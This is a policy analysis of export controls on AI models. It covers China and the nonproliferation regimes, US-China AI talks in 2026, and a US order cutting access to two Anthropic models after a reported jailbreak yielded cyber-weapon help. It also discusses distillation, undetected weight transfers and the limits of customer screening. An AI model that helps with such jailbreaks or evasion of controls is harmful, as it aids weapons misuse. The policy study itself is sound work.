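In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia dozens of DF-3 missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres, ten times the range at which the MTCR's strictest controls begin. According to NTI, the sale caused an international uproar and helped to strengthen the regime, which was then a year old. In 2010 the US Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States questioned China's commitment to the MTCR because China had reportedly sold sensitive missile technology to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea.

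Those cases are old, and they are weak evidence of how China would treat an AI model today. More recently, the European Union has imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that it accuses of supplying dual-use goods or weapons systems to Russia's military industry. Under the consensus rule, a regime member could keep China out by objecting, without having to prove that the Chinese government had approved those sales.

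China's use of its own export controls is a newer problem. Since 2023 it has added critical minerals and the technology for processing them to its national control list, going far beyond what the regimes cover. According to SIPRI, China used these controls to respond first to American technology restrictions and later to the Trump administration's tariffs. It also restricted exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

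In another case, China imposed export restrictions on European companies one day after the EU announced its sanctions on the Chinese suppliers. The Chinese government said it was responding to the companies' arms sales to Taiwan, but the timing suggests retaliation. China has imposed some controls suddenly and withdrawn others quickly, without a clear technical justification. A regime depends on participants believing one another when they explain why an item is dangerous, and this record would make it harder for them to trust a Chinese proposal on AI.

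The same criticism applies to the United States, which has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. SIPRI thinks both countries are eroding the trust that the regimes need. It also found that China has not publicly acknowledged how far its controls have diverged from the regimes' lists.

### China's case against the regimes

China accepts export controls in general. The State Council Information Office's *China's Export Controls* (2021) calls them "a standard international practice". But China objects that a small group of mostly rich countries decides which technologies other countries may buy, and uses security as a reason to hold back those countries' development.

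China has argued at the United Nations that many export restrictions, especially those on developing countries, go further than the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons justify. Those treaties ban the weapons but also support peaceful trade in the underlying technology. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, which draws on these treaties. It adopted further resolutions under the same title in 2022 and 2024.

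| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support rose from about 60% of the votes for or against in 2021 to 66% in 2024, according to the record of the 2024 resolution. Turnout explains some of the increase, because 19 more states voted or abstained in 2024. The number against did not change, so China has gained support among other states without reducing the opposition, which includes most of the regimes' members. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not require states to change their export controls.

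*Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 27 sponsors of the 2021 text. Most were developing countries, such as Algeria, Cuba, Ethiopia and Pakistan. Russia was also a sponsor, although it helps write the lists of three regimes. Kazakhstan was another, although it has promised to follow the rules of both the Australia Group and the MTCR, so a state can evidently criticise the regimes and still find their lists useful.

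In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, it was the first of China's general arms-control papers with a full chapter on security in "emerging fields", which covers AI and technology controls as well as outer space and cyberspace. China thus treats other countries' restrictions on technology as a matter for arms-control diplomacy. The white paper also emphasises China's active part in the NSG and its contacts with the other regimes, which SIPRI reads as recognition that the regimes set the global standard.

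Chinese officials make a similar argument about AI. After ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, the foreign ministry called AI a common asset of humanity and opposed "exclusive blocs", according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article adds that leaving China out would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of an important market.

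The best answer to China's complaint is that the regimes list items, not countries, and that their members license most ordinary civilian trade. This answer is fairly strong for a machine that can enrich uranium but weaker for advanced chips, because the United States went beyond the regimes' lists to restrict chip exports to China specifically. An entry on general AI models would be hard to defend to the 105 states that supported the 2024 resolution, since their hospitals and universities would want the same models. An entry on a few closed tools for designing viruses would affect far fewer people.

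### How much time a control buys without China

Export controls on a product work only if they cover its main suppliers. The founders of the NSG understood this in 1975, when Western suppliers met with the Soviet Union despite the Cold War. The Western suppliers needed to know that a country refused a reactor part by West Germany could not simply order it from the Soviet Union, but they did not have to trust Soviet intentions in general.

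The benefit of a control on an AI model can be measured in months. Let *L* be the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable model that anyone can download. Let *D* be the number of months between the closed model's release and the date a licence requirement first applies to it. The control is then useful for *L* − *D* months, or not at all if *D* is larger than *L*.

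In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Suppose the lag is six months, and an American company releases a closed model on 1 January that is much better than its predecessors at designing viruses. An equally good Chinese model would then be free to download on 1 July.

If a suitable entry were already in force on 1 January, the control would delay access by six months. If officials began drafting one only after seeing the model, and took the eleven months the United States needed for its control on DNA-synthesis software, the licence requirement would begin on 1 December. By then, anyone could have had the Chinese model for five months. A control that China does not join is therefore useful only if governments write it before the dangerous model exists, so they need a test that works for models nobody has built yet.

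Six months is also the longest delay this control could achieve. The leading American developers already keep the weights of their best models private for commercial reasons, so the control would prevent only the transfers they would otherwise have made. As long as the lag stayed the same, a buyer could still get any particular ability by waiting until about six months after the best closed models had it.

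A short delay could still be useful. In six months, companies that sell synthetic DNA might be able to update their screening, though that is too little time to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. Developers and governments would also have time to study what the closed model could do before everyone had something similar.

The lag probably differs between abilities, so a figure based on general benchmarks could mislead governments about a particular weapon. In Anthropic's drone simulations, for example, Claude Opus 5 hit its target far more often than the Chinese model Kimi K3. For some specialised biological tools there may be no lag at all. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 had already published its weights, so requiring a licence for a closed tool of the same quality would not have caused any delay.

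A control on American models would also do little to slow the Chinese developers who are catching up, since they train their own. Controls on chips could do more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced AI chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. He said Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind" (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Science and Technology Daily cites an Associated Press report that American controls had sped up the growth of China's chipmakers. If so, the controls may keep Chinese developers further behind for some years and then lose much of their effect.

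### What China and its developers already restrict

Some Chinese developers limit what their models can do even though no regime has ordered them to. The clearest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

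Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. This was a real sacrifice for a company competing on coding ability, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than the one before. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model on the missing material.

The same method might work better in biology, where fewer legitimate users need the dangerous material. If Chinese developers left data on dangerous viruses out of training, their models might take twelve months to match an American model at designing viruses and six months to match it at everything else. A control on the American model would then limit access to virus design for twice as long as access to other abilities. However, Moonshot's decision concerned hacking, and it does not show that Moonshot would do the same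 for biology or that other Chinese companies would follow.

The Chinese government has restricted some exports of AI. In August 2020, while the Chinese company ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok, the government added technology for personalised recommendations to its catalogue of restricted exports. Exporters of such technology need government permission, so the change gave China a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. It had no evident connection with weapons. No Chinese rule stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of its best model.

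### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026. Before the first, in Beijing in May, the Tech Policy Press article *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* urged the two countries to seek common ground on keeping AI models from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons.

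During the summit, Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The newsletter aisafetychina found no details of the dialogue's scope in the Chinese announcement. China may have shared the American aim, but it did not publicly commit to it.

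During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the AI commitments, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an almost identical American version. Neither version of the AI commitments mentions weapons development, export controls or non-state actors. Analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that such steps were still important because working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

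The incident channel could help if, for example, a Chinese company discovered that a terrorist group was using its model to work on a pathogen. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning would also come too late to recall a model whose weights were already public.

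Trade officials and company executives played a larger part in the 2026 summits than in President Biden's meetings with Xi, where diplomats dominated the delegations. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) credits this change with helping the two sides discuss more concrete mechanisms. Trade officials and executives may be better suited to discussing incident reports than weapons uplift, which would need specialists in biology and non-proliferation. The separate Board of Trade that the two countries created in 2026 is also unlikely to address weapons uplift. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, it appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods" and to leave out AI and export controls.

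*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. It adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Shared testing methods would be a useful first step toward a control on models, since the two governments would need to agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before they could agree to restrict it.

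Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

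This understanding concerns who decides to launch an attack, so a laboratory could fully comply while using AI to design a missile or a pathogen, with humans in charge at every step. The published results of the September and November meetings do not address AI help with weapons development. Officials may have discussed it in private at the dialogue session due in November, but neither government appears to have published an account of that session.

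### Ways to include China

| Option | Who has to agree | China's power over later rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a regime | Every participant, and China | A veto | One objection can stop it |
| Adherence | Mainly China | None | China would follow rules it did not help write |
| Parallel national controls | Each state for itself | Over its own rule only | No common check on wording or enforcement |
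| Bilateral understanding | The United States and China | Equal with the United States | Leaves out other suppliers |

Membership would give China the strongest reason to support a control-list entry, because China would have helped write it. SIPRI suggests that the regimes review China's pending applications and hopes that even small steps might encourage it to bring its controls back towards the common lists, though it calls this "highly challenging" at present. A single member can block an applicant. According to NTI, Italy alone vetoed India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, and India joined the following June only after the two countries reached a deal.

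China would also gain a veto over every later change. It has already used the consensus rule to oppose India's admission to the NSG. If China joined the Australia Group, the other members would lose much of what makes that group the best venue for an AI entry, including the chance to discuss American models in private.

China could announce that it would adhere to the Australia Group's lists without joining the group, which would avoid the veto. Albania and Montenegro did this in 2025, and China has already made a similar promise about the MTCR's guidelines. But China has spent years criticising small groups for making the rules, so it is unlikely to accept new ones from a group it cannot join. The Australia Group could make them easier to accept by consulting Chinese scientists on a draft.

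Parallel national controls would suit China better politically, because it could present an AI rule as its own decision. It has shown with critical minerals that it can impose controls very quickly. The United States and China could adopt the same technical test without signing an agreement, much as the willing Wassenaar states did with quantum computers. China might, however, use an AI control as it has used its mineral controls, tightening it against Japan or Europe during a dispute and relaxing it afterwards.

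All three options share a gap because the regimes exempt published software and technology. China could join the Australia Group, apply the group's entry on AI perfectly and still let Moonshot publish its model weights. Including China would lengthen *L* only if the Chinese government also restricted publication, which no regime currently commits its members to do.

A bilateral understanding could address the publication of model weights directly because it would not have to copy the regimes' rules. For example, each government could have its developers test new models for help with biological weapons and delay publishing the weights of any model that scored above an agreed threshold. Open weights would make such a promise fairly easy to check, since American experts could download and test each Chinese model. Chinese experts could test closed American models only through online access, so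 China would probably ask for something in return.

The two countries could agree on this faster than 42 states could agree on a list entry, and the dialogue on testing gives them a place to discuss it. But the arrangement would not bind developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end it abruptly. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

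## Licensing and enforcement when the export is access to a model

A licensing officer usually decides whether a known item can go to a known buyer. That process would work if a company wanted to copy a model's weights to a foreign data centre. But most users of a closed model only send questions to the developer's server, and a licensing office has little authority over this unless the law treats access as an export. In June 2026, the US government acted as if the law did, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models.

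### When remote access is an export

American officials had held for years that remote access was generally not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains the distinction. A company exports software if it sends the program abroad or offers it for download there. It exports nothing if it keeps the program on an American server and foreigners use it remotely, cannot download it, and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies have relied on three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. People use a closed chatbot remotely in the same way, although an individual answer might contain controlled technology.

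Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If model weights were controlled, a Californian laboratory might need a licence to let a French engineer on a work visa handle them, as if it were sending them to France.

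But the rule requires an actual release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

EU and British controls depend mainly on the recipient's location, not nationality. The EU's dual-use regulation covers sending software or technology electronically to a place outside the EU, and also "making available" either one electronically to people there. British law grew out of an earlier version of this regulation and uses similar wording. "Making available" clearly covers model weights that a foreign customer can download. It is less clear whether it covers access for a customer who gets only the model's answers, since she uses the software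 but never receives it.

| What happens | US dual-use rules | EU and UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| A company copies controlled weights to a server abroad | Export | Export |
| A foreign employee handles controlled weights inside the country | Deemed export | Generally not an export |
| A customer abroad puts questions to a closed model | Traditionally not an export | Unclear |
| The model sends that customer controlled technology | Probably an export | Probably an export |

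The US House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It was still pending in the Senate at the end of June. The House's decision to pass the bill suggests that the bureau does not already have this power.

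In November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced chips without classifying the access itself as an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule still applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive.

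The bureau can attach conditions to a chip's export because the chip crosses a border before anyone rents it. A model running on a server in Virginia does not cross a border when someone abroad uses it. The bureau cited the development of weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for the rule, but the rule would not affect a scientist abroad who asks an American chatbot about viruses.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

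Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to fewer customers. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that American officials had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

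On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

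This was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. The bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick relied on two legal powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before.
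- The export regulations let the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick's letter described a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no technical details. The dispute was really about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to make Fable help with a cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

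Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the jailbreak technique the company had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic believed that no provider could yet prevent every jailbreak, and that the government's standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It still supported giving officials the power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

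Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Company staff met officials almost daily.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter allowed trusted organisations on a list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI, a newsletter citing Reuters. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, the model the public had been using.

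On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it released current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

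The United States issued the order alone, out of concern about hacking and espionage. No export-control regime took part, and neither the government nor the company suggested that the jailbreak helped anyone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The order is still the best available evidence of what happens when a government tries to license access to a model.

### Doubts about the legal basis

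The government had a reasonable case for controlling the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export-control law because they are the actual technology. But the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected only foreign employees with access, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

For ordinary users, the department had to show that using a model amounted to receiving its technology. The Harvard essay suggests that the department might have pointed to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can, with difficulty, work out source code from it. This reply is persuasive for someone who asks a few questions but weaker for a foreign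 laboratory that collects millions of answers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises two further problems. Export controls cover technology only in relation to some other item, which Lutnick never identified. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. The law firm does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services.

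Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt as widely disseminated software. That argument would have been difficult to make, because the company had given the public access to the software without distributing it.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as required. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from a company.

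An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have settled whether access to a model is an export.

### Speed, precision and allied users

The order took effect within hours, three days after Fable's launch. The Australia Group's control on DNA-synthesis software took months, even though hardly anybody objected. A national government can therefore respond to a dangerous ability that testers discover after release, which a regime could not do in time. But three days would be enough for someone to ask a model for help with a weapon, and switching the model off would not take back the answers it had already given.

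The department saved time by naming two products without publishing a test that anyone could apply to another model, but this made the control less precise. The four House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had measured them all against the same standard. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the control denied a foreign intelligence officer very little. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could put technical thresholds in the temporary category it once used for satellite-image software. Developers would then know in advance which models were of concern.

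The order was meant to keep the models from a few intelligence services, but it cut off every user, including Americans to whom it did not apply. Anthropic said the government had in effect recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The order did not exempt allies, even though Britain had helped to test Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. At the G7, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against depending too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* (2026) argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, but a hospital or bank that suddenly loses a service has reason to look for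 another supplier, whatever the US government intended.

William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, also argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones. He thinks this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. The 18-day interruption was too short to show whether many customers would leave permanently. Reinsch also warns that loose controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, and he doubts that developers can ever permanently fix a model's safeguards.

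### A control applied by dozens of licensing offices

To control access to models that could design dangerous viruses, the Australia Group's members would first have to agree that access counts as an export. Otherwise, if Ireland treated access as an export and the United States did not, a developer running the same model in both countries could avoid the Irish control on Brazilian users by sending all their questions to its American server.

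Licensing offices would also need a way to handle the volume of applications. If a developer had a million foreign users and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 officers. No government is likely to pay for that, and most users would give up before their licences arrived.

An office could instead give the developer one broad licence with conditions, such as keeping certain safeguards running, refusing service to named institutions and reporting suspicious users. This would resemble the agreement that ended the American order. The officer would then judge how well the developer controlled its model rather than whether each customer was trustworthy.

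A small licensing office would find it hard to test a model's safeguards. The US government could turn to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK to its AI Security Institute, but many Australia Group members have no comparable body. Members could agree to accept one institute's tests. Otherwise, British officials might suspend a licence because of a jailbreak while a dozen other countries kept theirs in force.

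After the American controls ended, Anthropic proposed that companies and security researchers use a common score for the severity of jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026). Governments could use such a score to decide when to suspend a licence. They would need to agree on it before an emergency, because the Australia Group's usual consultations would be too slow for a jailbreak that spreads online in a day.

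### Checking customers

A chatbot company may know little more about a customer than an e-mail address and a payment card. Neither proves nationality, and a customer can hide her location by connecting through a server in another country.

Many business customers build a model into their own software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer knows which company holds the account but not necessarily which employee asked the question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to the restricted models. Companies also had to find out whether foreign staff or contractors used those tools, and whether another provider might still be passing requests to the models under a different name.

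Even a good screening method would produce mostly false alarms among ordinary users. Suppose 100 of a model's 10 million users want help with a weapon, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 of those 100 people, along with about 100,000 other users. If 1,000 laboratories applied for a specialised virus model and five were fronts for weapons programmes, the same check would flag about 14 laboratories, including four or five of the fronts, which is few enough for officials to investigate.

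Customer checks are much more useful when a developer restricts its most dangerous model to a small group. Developers already do this with models that have strong hacking abilities. On the day of the partial authorisation for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A developer could do the same in biology by giving only vetted laboratories access to a model's full abilities with viruses, and giving other customers a version that refuses requests to use those abilities.

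Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this process. Participation is legally voluntary, but a developer that declined would be taking a considerable risk.

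When access to a model is restricted, the developer and one government largely choose the partners who can use it. The first organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 again were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. If the same approach governed a model useful for vaccines, allied health agencies would want to know before an outbreak how to qualify for access.

### Detecting what has left the country

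Customs officers cannot inspect a download the way they can inspect a crate. A one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sender encrypted it, an outsider watching the traffic could not tell it from any other large file.

The developer has a much better chance of noticing when someone copies the weights. It can limit who may copy them, cap how much data leaves the servers that hold them, and log every transfer. A government auditor could compare those logs with the company's licences. Such audits would catch careless employees and many dishonest ones, though an annual audit may find a theft long after it happened.

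A model's answers are harder to audit than its weights because they are numerous and small. For Fable, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. If Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days, inspectors who came once a year would find only about 8% of the year's conversations. US exporters normally have to keep export records for five years. Applying that rule to conversations would give investigators far more evidence but would also leave AI companies holding years of patients' questions and business secrets.

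Auditors could look for patterns instead of reading everything. A laboratory distilling a model has to ask it an enormous number of questions, perhaps through many accounts, and this activity shows up in the billing records. Someone who needs help with one step of making a pathogen might ask only a dozen questions, so finding that person would depend on the developer's own filters flagging them.

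The Bureau of Industry and Security has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More investigators would help with smuggled chips and suspicious companies, but to enforce controls on access to models, they would still depend on records that only the developer holds.

### Cloud laboratories

Biology has a similar problem with cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for customers who may never visit them. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) examines how export controls under the Australia Group's lists and EU law would apply to these labs.

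A customer registers with personal details, an affiliation and a payment method, then designs an experiment in the laboratory's software. She may mail in her own samples or use the laboratory's materials. Robots run the experiment while she monitors the incoming data and adjusts her instructions. She then downloads the results, and the laboratory may send her the physical products.

A French customer who sends a listed toxin to a laboratory outside the EU needs an export licence, and the laboratory may need one to send a listed product back. Catch-all controls can also apply to unlisted materials. It is less certain whether controls cover the digital steps. The customer's instructions could count as controlled technology, but Brockmann and colleagues think this unlikely. The results might also count, although many would be at an early enough stage to qualify for the basic research exemption.

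A customer who uses the laboratory's own materials and receives only data is in much the same position as a chatbot user, because she benefits from controlled equipment that never leaves the building. If she and the laboratory are in the same country, there is no export.

Cloud laboratories are still easier to supervise than chatbots because there are few of them, their staff can inspect what the robots are making, and large-scale production of a weapons agent would probably attract attention. Brockmann and colleagues warn that a small amount could go unnoticed among other products, and that current screening might not stop a determined customer who hid their identity. A state weapons programme could, for example, order experiments through a genuine university.

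Checks at cloud laboratories would apply no matter which AI model had helped design the experiment. A user who had downloaded an open-weight model anonymously would still have to give the laboratory a name, a payment method and a set of instructions. Many of the companies entering biotechnology are start-ups with little experience of export controls, so Brockmann and colleagues recommend that Australia Group members write guidance for cloud laboratories and contact them directly.
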